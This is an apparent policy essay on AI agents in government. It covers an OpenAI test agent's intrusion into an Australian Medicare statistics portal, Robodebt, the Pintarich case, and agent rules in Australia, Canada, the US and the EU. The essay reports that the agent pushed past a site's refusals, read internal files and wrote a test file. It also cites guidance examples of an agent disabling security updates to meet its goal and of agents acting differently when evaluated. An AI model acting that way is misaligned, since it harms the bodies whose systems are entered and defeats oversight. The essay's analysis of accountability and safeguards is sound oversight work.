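The government and OpenAI agree that the agent does not appear to have reached anyone's medical records. Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive". In November he said that "no information was got that involves people's personal details", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI said, more cautiously, that its review had "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". It told Information Age that the information the agent accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names".

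OpenAI told the agency by email that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed login details, deleted data or kept a way back in. The test file was probably harmless, but it shows that the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it.

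The damage was small mainly because the portal, a standalone system, held aggregate statistics. Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network. If the portal had held individual claims, the same conduct could have exposed people's medical histories.

Albanese said the agent may also have used the websites of the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles described these visits as apparently "entirely normal", with access only to public information. The agent may have obtained only public information, but according to the later timeline it tried to get non-public data from the institute. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data from at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*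 (2026).

### An agent that worked around a refusal

The hijacking tests described earlier measure whether an agent will follow instructions from an outsider. This agent was working on the task OpenAI had given it, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. It was not a confused deputy either, because OpenAI had no special permissions on the portal for it to misuse.

The agent probably persisted after being refused because its task was to find an answer and nothing in the test reliably made it treat a refusal as a reason to stop. A human research assistant would normally take a government website's refusal as final, or at least ask someone. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and Marles compared its conduct to scaling a fence, but these descriptions make it sound more defiant than it probably was.

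OpenAI remains responsible for the test because it ran a model with reduced safeguards and let it contact real websites. Software outside the model could have restricted the agent to a list of approved sites, or to saved copies of them, though this would have made the test a less realistic measure of online research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would add monitoring during the training of new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Monitoring can shorten an intrusion, but it prevents one only if it can block the agent's actions before they take effect.

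The Medicare case was one of many. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Agents from its competitor Anthropic have also broken into other organisations' websites, but Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

### Why the agency did not notice

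Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. In September Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has not published an answer.

The portal's age may be part of the problem. Gallagher has asked for its data to be moved to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better-protected site for open data. The move should protect this data, but it won't help the agency notice an intrusion elsewhere.

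A 2024 audit had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations from the Australian National Audit Office. The audit focused mainly on keeping services running after a major attack, so it is weak evidence about monitoring on a minor statistics site.

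In principle, software could detect the pattern the agent left, in which a visitor is refused several times and then receives files that no visitor should get. Refusals alone would make a poor alarm because search engines and other automated visitors are constantly refused. An alarm triggered when a visitor receives such files should go off much less often.

Services Australia also missed the email at first. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that nobody monitored the mailbox around the clock. The email arrived early on a Thursday, and staff found it on Friday afternoon and began to validate it on Monday. A daily afternoon check would have found it on Thursday. The agency has a security centre that operates day and night, and the centre's analysts worked on the case on Monday evening. If they had also been monitoring the mailbox, the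 agency could have started four days earlier at almost no cost.

### The late notice, and a duty to notify

News of the intrusion took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and it then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. The news took another nine days to get from the agency to the prime minister's office. Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" is fair, but the government was responsible for about a tenth of the delay.

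OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This reason has some merit, because its security team had found the case in a review of billions of test and training runs, and a vague warning to each of 100 organisations would have sent many people searching for problems that might not exist. But while OpenAI checked its facts, the agency could not repair a weakness that anyone else could have found. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

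OpenAI also chose a poor channel, emailing its report of a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox for tips from the public. On its page for such tips, *Report a cyber security system risk*, Services Australia directs reports of cyberattacks to the Australian Signals Directorate instead and tells people not to try to access the agency's systems. The email did disclose what the model had done, but staff reading that mailbox expected reports of possible weaknesses, not of an intrusion that had already happened.

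Australia's government now plans to make AI companies report such incidents rapidly, though it has not set a deadline. The event that starts the reporting period may matter more than the period's length. If companies had 72 hours from first recording an intrusion, OpenAI would have had to notify the agency by 15 August, 26 days before it did. If the 72 hours began only once the company had confirmed the facts, its email of 10 September might have been on time. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew, so the law would also need to require monitoring, because companies that rarely check their logs will find few incidents to report.

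A government review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections for information that companies share about cyber incidents. Without such protections, a company has less reason to examine its logs closely, because the results could be used to prosecute it. But the protections could also let a careless company escape punishment by reporting promptly. A reasonable compromise would protect the contents of the report but leave investigators free to prove the conduct from other evidence. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement of its planned law did not mention these protections.

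The duty should also specify whom to tell. If the government had a single contact, staffed day and night, a foreign company would not have to guess which mailbox someone monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### The review, the police and the law

In September Albanese announced a taskforce and promised urgent advice on whether to refer the case to the Australian Federal Police. The prime minister's department then led a rapid review with several other agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

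Marles said the report shows that "we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Nobody outside government can check this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that the agency missed for twelve weeks. Services Australia also helped carry out the review, so in Bovens's terms one of the actors was part of the forum. Parliament has been a better forum so far, since it questioned Kwon in public and obtained the emails. One recommendation does address the agency's part, by asking the government to clarify when and how agencies must report and escalate incidents.

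The police have not investigated. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that they told the parliamentary inquiry nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and some experts wanted OpenAI charged. When a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

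The difficulty is probably intent, because intrusion offences generally depend on what a person meant to do or knew, and OpenAI's staff apparently neither intended the break-in nor knew of it at the time. The review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that ...". Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, but courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable when a company tests an agent on the open internet.

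As of early December 2026, the law had not changed. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could impose significant penalties, but it has not published a draft, a start date or a threshold for which companies the new law would cover.

### If the agent belongs to a public body

Suppose the agent in the imaginary benefits office is trying to confirm a claimant's new rent. It tries to look up her address in a city housing register, is denied access and gets in anyway. The benefits office is now in OpenAI's position, but worse off in one respect, because its agent was handling a claimant's file and may have left her details in the housing authority's system.

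Australia's proposed rules would largely not cover this case. The reporting duty would apply to companies that make the most advanced models, and the suggested offence would apply to the company that developed the model. Neither would apply to the benefits office, although it set the agent's permissions and decided which websites the agent could contact.

The office can reduce the risk beforehand by limiting the agent to a list of permitted sites, enforced by software outside the model. When another body refuses access, the same software can end the task and hand the question to an official. A mistyped address will sometimes interrupt the agent this way, but a caseworker can sort that out in a minute. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to set alerts for unauthorised behaviour and be able to halt an agent during a task. OpenAI says it spends more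 than $500,000 a day searching its old records for incidents. An office that handles 2,000 letters a day has far less to search, and could check every night for cases where its agent got past a refusal.

If the agent gets in anyway, the office should stop it, preserve the logs and telephone the other body's security team the same day. The caller should say that the office's agent entered the system, give the times and the agent's account, and admit what the office does not yet know. A separate agent identity would help the housing authority pick out the agent's requests in its logs.

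The office's managers might want to delay the call until they have finished their own investigation, as OpenAI did, or agreed on a public statement with the minister. A written procedure should therefore name the person who makes the call and let them make it without approval.

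## Robodebt and the question of who answers for an automated public decision

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) used an automated system known as Robodebt to claim welfare debts without a proper legal basis. The system used simple arithmetic rather than an AI agent, but a Royal Commission, an anti-corruption commission and the Federal Court have examined who was responsible. Officials had received written warnings about the law before the scheme began, and most of the compensation came more than ten years later.

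### How averaging produced false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period they covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $200 earned in that fortnight. (These rules and amounts are invented.) A student receives the benefit for the first half of the year, when she earns nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The system averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight and reduces her benefit to $100 for each fortnight she was out of work. It therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $400, or $5,200, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

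Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter, he warned about averaging in 2017 but could hardly believe the government was using it.

The system then sent the person a request to explain the difference, and anyone who did not supply enough information was treated as owing the calculated sum. The student would have had to prove that she did not owe $5,200, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. The government collected these sums by reducing later benefits and taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts.

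According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded or cancelled the debts. In 2021 it agreed to pay $112 million to settle a class action. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation.

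News reports put the total cost of Robodebt at about $2.4 billion. The breakdown in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* includes all the cancelled debts, more than half of which the government never collected. The refunds and the two settlements come to about $1.4 billion.

About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid unlawful debts can generally take a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, such as up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individual payments should start in mid-2028, almost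 nine years after the scheme ended.

### Who knew, and why the scheme continued

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reconstructed what officials and ministers knew, and the Federal Court quoted its findings at length.

| Date | What people in government knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law, which looked to actual fortnightly income | The Department of Human Services went on developing the plan |
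| February 2015 | A memo told two ministers that the plan needed a change in the law | Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed to its development |
| March 2015 | The Cabinet proposal left out averaging and said no new law was necessary | Cabinet approved the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent | The government continued it until November 2019 |

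The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission found that pressure to deliver savings spread down through the departments. When the Cabinet proposal reversed the legal position without explanation, Morrison did not ask why. The commission concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

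Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the departments kept using it on other people. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials deceived the Ombudsman's office. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from 2016, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes on the "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

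Robodebt's calculation was therefore easy to understand, and anyone with the student's payslips could have found the error by hand. The people who understood the legal problem either concealed it or did not pursue it, and a more transparent computer system would not have changed that.

Few individuals have suffered serious consequences. By June 2024 a public service inquiry had found that seven current and former officials breached their obligations, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but later did. In March 2026 it found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services over the Cabinet proposal and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading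 the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and the former department head Kathryn Campbell, according to the national welfare council, ACOSS (2026).

Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) says prosecutors could not use key admissions in court. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption body can force people to answer questions, but the law keeps those answers out of a criminal case against them. Forcing answers gave the public a fuller explanation but weakened the consequences. Australia would face a similar choice with the protected incident reports proposed after the Medicare breach.

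### Pintarich: when a computer's letter is not a decision

As part of the 2021 settlement, the government consented to court declarations that some of its Robodebt decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's earlier case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned whether a computer-generated letter expressed a decision.

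In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with".

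Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter offering to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which was sent without his reading it. The letter called this a "payout figure" and said it included interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money relying on the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was an error and that he still owed the interest, which had grown to about $361,000 by August 2015. It eventually waived part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already waived nearly all of it in the letter and could not decide the matter again.

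All three appeal judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two ruled against him. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The office had therefore made no decision in December 2014 and was free to make one later.

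AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces the two-part test to an earlier immigration case. Justice Kerr, who dissented, objected that the earlier case concerned a different problem, when a decision becomes final. Nobody in that case doubted that a tribunal member had reached a conclusion. Kerr thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government computers already made decisions in bulk.

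Kerr would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. On that test Pintarich should have won, just as he would have if Celantano had signed a badly typed letter without reading it. Kerr also pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, because officials and automated systems now depend so much on each other.

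Kerr was probably right about how often the problem will arise. Suppose the agent in the imaginary benefits office tells a claimant in writing that she need not repay an old £900 overpayment, and she spends the money on a deposit for a flat. On the majority's reasoning, the office could say that no official had considered her case and still ask for the £900. If the agent instead demanded £900 she did not owe, the same reasoning might help her resist, but it could also leave her without a "decision" to challenge through the usual procedure.

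The majority had a reasonable concern, because an agency should not always have to honour a computer's mistake. But Kerr's test deals with the worst abuse, because it protects only people who had no reason to doubt the letter. A claimant who hijacked the agent to get her debt waived could not rely on the test. The ruling is also narrower than it may seem, because it concerned one power in tax law and the court refused to consider late arguments that the letter was a contract or a promise the office had to keep.

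### Three agents and one wrong payment

In Pintarich's case, investigators could at least ask Celantano what he had been thinking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a harder case in their guidance of May 2026. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. Together they approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

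In the benefits office, this could happen to a claimant whose rent has risen from £650 to £700 a month. The planning agent requests "the rent in the lease". Her file contains the new lease and an old one for a previous home at £560, and the retrieval agent returns £560. The third agent then changes her recorded rent from £650 to £560 instead of £700. Each log shows an agent doing roughly what another had requested. The fault could lie in the vague request, the choice of lease or the lack of a final check, and different people are responsible for each.

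A caseworker reviewing the payment could find the mistake by opening both leases. She could correct this claimant's payment, but could not tell why the retrieval agent selected the old lease or whether it has done the same in other cases. It would be fair to hold her responsible for approving a figure she had the time and documents to check, but not for the way the agents pass work to each other.

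A minister who will never see the lease can still know which decisions the agents make, what law permits this and how often tests found errors. The Royal Commission held Morrison to a similar standard. It did not expect him to check payslips, but it did expect him to ask why a legal objection had disappeared. A minister can also explain why the government adopted the agents, suspend them or propose a change in the law.

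The agency is in the best position to put things right, because it holds all the files and can repay claimants without waiting to find out which agent erred. How well it can explain the error depends on the record-keeping it set up beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, and references showing where the main parts of an answer came from. A reference to the old lease next to the £560 would explain most of the error here. In a submission to the Royal Commission, UNSW Allens Hub (2023) argued that records should show which public body made a decision and that this body should have to prove it was right. Under that rule, the student would not have had to search for her payslips.

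A supplier that built the three agents may know things the agency can't, such as that the retrieval agent often picks the wrong lease in other cities too. It could explain the design and correct the fault for every customer at once. But the supplier has a commercial reason to blame the office's untidy files, and the claimant usually has no contract with it. The agency therefore needs a contract that entitles it to the design records, test results and prompt notice of faults found elsewhere.

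The developer of the underlying language model knows how it trained the model and how often the model makes mistakes in tests. The developer may never see the claimant's file, and even with the file it probably couldn't reliably explain the choice of £560. It can release a better model, but the new version may make different mistakes, so the office would have to test the agents again. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agent, so it could search its own records. When a public body runs the agent, the relevant records may be split among three organisations.

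That division would make an inquiry harder. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* counts 39 witnesses in the anti-corruption investigation, including 28 public servants and four people who worked for the consultancy PwC. Most of the people who could explain Robodebt were within the government's reach. With agents, companies would hold much of the knowledge, and an Australian commission would have more trouble compelling testimony from those that are abroad.

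### Whether agents create a new accountability gap

Some people respond to worries about AI agents by saying that the public body always remains liable. Robodebt largely supports this view where money is concerned. Justice Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement, thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its officials' actions, since they were doing their jobs and Cabinet had approved the scheme. The benefits office would likewise owe the claimant her missing rent money whichever agent had made the error.

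However, liability for further harm can depend on what people knew. The 2021 settlement dealt with claims for repayment and negligence. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, which supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. Claimants must show that an official knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers, and that this caused the damage. They must also show that the official intended the harm, knew it was likely or was recklessly indifferent to the risk. The $475 million, more than four times the first settlement, was based partly on this new claim.

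If three agents underpaid 5,000 claimants and nobody in the office realised, no official might have the knowledge that misfeasance requires. The claimants could recover their money and perhaps sue for negligence, but a misfeasance claim would probably fail. Their lawyers could argue recklessness, since the joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but ignoring general advice is much weaker evidence than ignoring written advice that a particular scheme needs a new law.

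Widespread errors are also harder to correct when agents make them. Robodebt applied one faulty method, so once the government admitted the fault, it could search for every debt based on averaging. Agents are less consistent, so finding an error over one lease does not identify the other people affected. At ten minutes a file, checking all 400,000 claimants would take about 67,000 hours, or 37 years for one person working full time. A random sample of 1,000 files would show roughly how common the error is, but not whose payments are wrong among the remaining claimants.

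The reply about liability is therefore right about repayment, but it doesn't cover explanation or correction. Officials concealed the explanation for Robodebt, and a Royal Commission could force them to reveal it. There may be no adequate explanation for the choice of the wrong lease. This adds a difficulty to the old problem of many hands, though the office could partly avoid it by letting agents collect the documents but having ordinary software calculate the payment, and by requiring a stored source for every figure. The agents would be less flexible, but the office could then search for every payment based on an old lease.

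Liability alone is also a weak deterrent, and this part of the accountability gap existed well before AI agents. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, and Cassandra Goldie, the head of ACOSS, complained in 2025 that the people who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held accountable.

### Australian law in December 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission recommended considering one, with a clear route to review, plain-language notice that a computer is involved, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, the commission also wanted the government to consider a body with power to audit such systems. The government responded broadly favourably in November 2023 and held a public consultation from November 2024 to January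 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to tell people when automation determined an outcome, and would let humans override the result. According to Kate Chaney MP (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own rules.

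The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, has a rule that partly addresses the problem in Pintarich. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) says that a system making an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. It adds that the law should name someone in connection with the system, usually the minister, the head of the agency or the public body itself. Parliament can then provide that the computer's output counts as an official decision, as it already has for the registration of business names. Such a law would make it much harder for an agency to disown a letter, but it would not help anyone discover why three agents chose the wrong lease.

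A disability insurance bill would allow automation even where a decision involves discretion or forming "a state of mind", according to *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, Feedbagel's digest of a news report. The bill would remove the majority's objection in Pintarich by statute and let computers make the kind of judgement for which people most need reasons.

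A narrower duty, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, requires privacy policies to include details about automated decisions (HSF Kramer, *What is ADM?*, 2025). Its scope is not yet clear. In May the privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked for views on what makes a computer program "substantially and directly related" to a decision, and its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) treats generative AI with human oversight as an edge case. An agency whose AI agents recommend payments for a caseworker to approve would have to work out whether its privacy policy must mention the agents.

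## The rules governments have written for their own agents

Governments have published plenty of advice about AI agents, but little of it is binding. The binding rules that would cover an agent in a benefits office mostly concern automated decisions or AI in general, and the European Union has postponed its own until December 2027. Nearly all the rules depend on people supervising or approving what the agent does. Approval can work well for a few important actions, but it becomes expensive and unreliable when officials must approve everything.

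### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), one of the partners, announced it on 30 April. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, although it needs only one person's |
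| Design and configuration | The system checks a permission once, at start-up, and the agent keeps it after it should have ended |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of keeping a server running turns off security updates, because updates require a restart |
| Structural | Agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system runs out of capacity |
| Accountability | The same request leads to different actions on different days, and the logs are too long to show why |

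Security teams already know how to deal with excessive permissions and poor configuration. An agent's behaviour is harder to deal with, because the agent that turns off updates is pursuing the goal it was given and no attacker is involved. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software.

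Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether the organisation could drop a repetitive task, which may be safer than giving it to an agent.

The agencies advise organisations that go ahead to introduce agents in stages. The imaginary benefits office could first let its agent read letters and suggest a new rent. After a month, the agent could fill in the form for an official to confirm, and later it could make changes of less than £20 by itself. If errors increased, the office would withdraw that last permission. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, thorough logs, a way to return to an earlier version of the agent, and settings that make the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain.

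Some of these measures are weaker than they sound. Going back to last month's version repairs the agent, but the office also needs a record of every old amount to restore the payments that the faulty version changed. Stopping when uncertain requires the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, and the agencies explain that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to notice when a question is beyond their knowledge. The office would do better to have ordinary software stop the agent in specific situations, such as when a file contains two leases.

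The agencies suggest that several agents approve each other's work for moderately risky actions, with a person joining them when the stakes are high. This could catch random mistakes, but it would help less against a hidden instruction if all the agents run on the same model.

### Canada's advice on agents and its binding rule on decisions

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* offers federal employees similar advice in more practical terms. Its first principle for agents, bounded autonomy, means tightly limiting an agent's data, tools and permissions, and showing users what it may do with a plain label such as "draft only". The second, recoverability, means that staff can pause the agent and quickly return to a safe state, using logs that the agent cannot change.

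A person should confirm any action that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates something, unless the action has demonstrably low impact and is trivial to reverse. When an agent's owner leaves, the department should pause the agent, switch it off or formally give it a new owner. Otherwise, the supply clerk's agent could go on ordering tyres after she has moved to another base.

One of the guide's illustrative cases shows that a permission can allow more than its label suggests. An agent drafts replies to requests and sends each request to the right team. Some of these steps also close the request automatically in the ticketing system, so during a busy period the agent starts closing requests that still need work. The guide then describes a well-prepared team whose agent isn't given the ability to change a request's status but still triggers closures. An alert reveals the problem, and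 staff reopen the requests using a tested procedure. The guide presents this as a success, and the recovery did work, but the "draft only" label was wrong. A department should find out what each permission does in its older systems before relying on such a label.

Under the guide, departments should also treat outside text as data to analyse, "not instructions to follow". No department can guarantee that a language model will do this, so departments still have to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

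Canada also has a binding rule, the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The details here come from the 2023 version, and the secretariat planned to publish a revision in late spring 2025. The directive predates today's agents but covers them when they make an administrative decision about someone or help an official make one.

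The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that a department must complete before using such a system. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and the department must publish the result. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A level III system also needs approval from the head of the department, and a level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

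Several of these requirements address problems that arose in Robodebt or could arise with agents. The department must tell people how to challenge a decision and, for more consequential systems, explain each refusal of a benefit. It must also keep the right to examine and test a supplier's software, which would help an office learn why an agent chose the wrong lease. A senior official is responsible for meeting the requirements, and breaches can have consequences for individuals as well as institutions. This comes fairly close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although the government enforces the rule against itself.

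The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score, a summary or a recommendation. A Canadian version of Futian's permit check would therefore fall under the directive, but a telephone agent that only directs callers to published information probably would not.

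The directive exempts software that merely automates calculations or applies criteria set out in law. A department might have claimed this exemption for Robodebt's averaging. The argument would have been poor, because averaging replaced the fortnightly figures that the law required. But departments decide with their own lawyers whether the exemption applies, so outsiders might never have heard about the claim. The directive covers about 97 institutions and excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems.

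### The American memoranda and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, the president's budget office sets the rules through memoranda. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, M-25-22 covers how they buy it, and M-26-04 covers ideological bias in the language models they buy. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, signed a directive on 11 March that applies all three to its own work (GSA, 2026). Agencies must have AI governance boards, report on their uses of AI, assess the risks regularly and be ready to stop using systems that do not comply.

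The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which M-25-21 defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) gives the example of the face-matching software in Login.gov, the federal sign-in service. That software gets additional testing, human review and continuous monitoring. Because the output must be "a principal basis" for the decision, an agency has more room to argue that its agent merely assists than it would under Canada's directive.

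The published summary of the March directive does not mention agents. The directive excludes purchases of common commercial products with built-in AI, as long as the AI is not their main purpose. That is reasonable for a spelling checker, but assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot also come with ordinary office software, so an agency might find it hard to decide whether the exclusion applies to them.

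The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper. It generally classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. AI that sorts emergency calls is in the same class. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register the use in an EU database. It must then keep the system's logs for at least six months, report serious incidents to the supplier and the regulator, and assign trained people to oversee the system. Anyone harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it.

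AI that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task is exempt, unless it profiles people. A benefits office might try to claim this exemption for an agent that reads letters and fills in forms.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as National Law Review reported. The delay has a practical justification, because the technical standards suppliers need were late. But it also gives public bodies 16 more months to install agents before the duties apply, and a system is harder to assess properly once an office depends on it.

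### The rules side by side

| | Joint guidance | Canada's guide | Canada's directive | US memoranda | EU AI Act, high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | No | Yes | Yes, for federal agencies | Yes, but postponed |
| Impact assessment | Advises a risk assessment | Advises an analysis of possible harms | Required and published | Required for high-impact uses | Required for public bodies |
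| Inventory | A registry of agents | An ID and an owner for each agent | Published assessments, but no list of agents | A list of AI uses | Registration in an EU database |
| Human approval | For high-impact actions | For most actions that change something | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Human oversight of high-impact uses | Trained people oversee the system |
| Logging | All of an agent's operations | All actions, beyond the agent's control | Records of decisions | Monitoring, with no specific rule for agents | Logs kept for at least six months |
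| Incident reporting | Internal response plans | Internal escalation | No specific duty | Ordinary rules for security incidents | Serious incidents, to supplier and regulator |
| Redress | None | Ways for staff to correct results | Explanation and a way to challenge | Human review and appeal for high-impact uses | Explanation and complaint to a regulator |

The two documents written specifically for agents have the most useful rules on logs and permissions, but they are not binding and give a claimant no rights. The binding rules protect her better, but they were written for decisions or systems. An agent may take 50 small steps before anything that looks like a decision, and a mistake in any of them can affect her payment.

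### How much people can approve

Approving every agent session at the Pentagon would take a lot of staff time. In April its staff used their agents about 180,000 times a week, or roughly 25,000 times a day. If an official spent two minutes approving each session, this would take about 833 staff hours a day, the full-time work of more than 100 people.

The reviewers would also find it hard to stay alert. Suppose one session in 500 contains a serious mistake, which makes 50 mistakes a day. Each reviewer, checking 240 sessions a day, would come across one about every two days. People who monitor a system that is nearly always right tend to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Ten mistakes would get through each day if reviewers caught 80% of them, and 30 if they caught only 40%.

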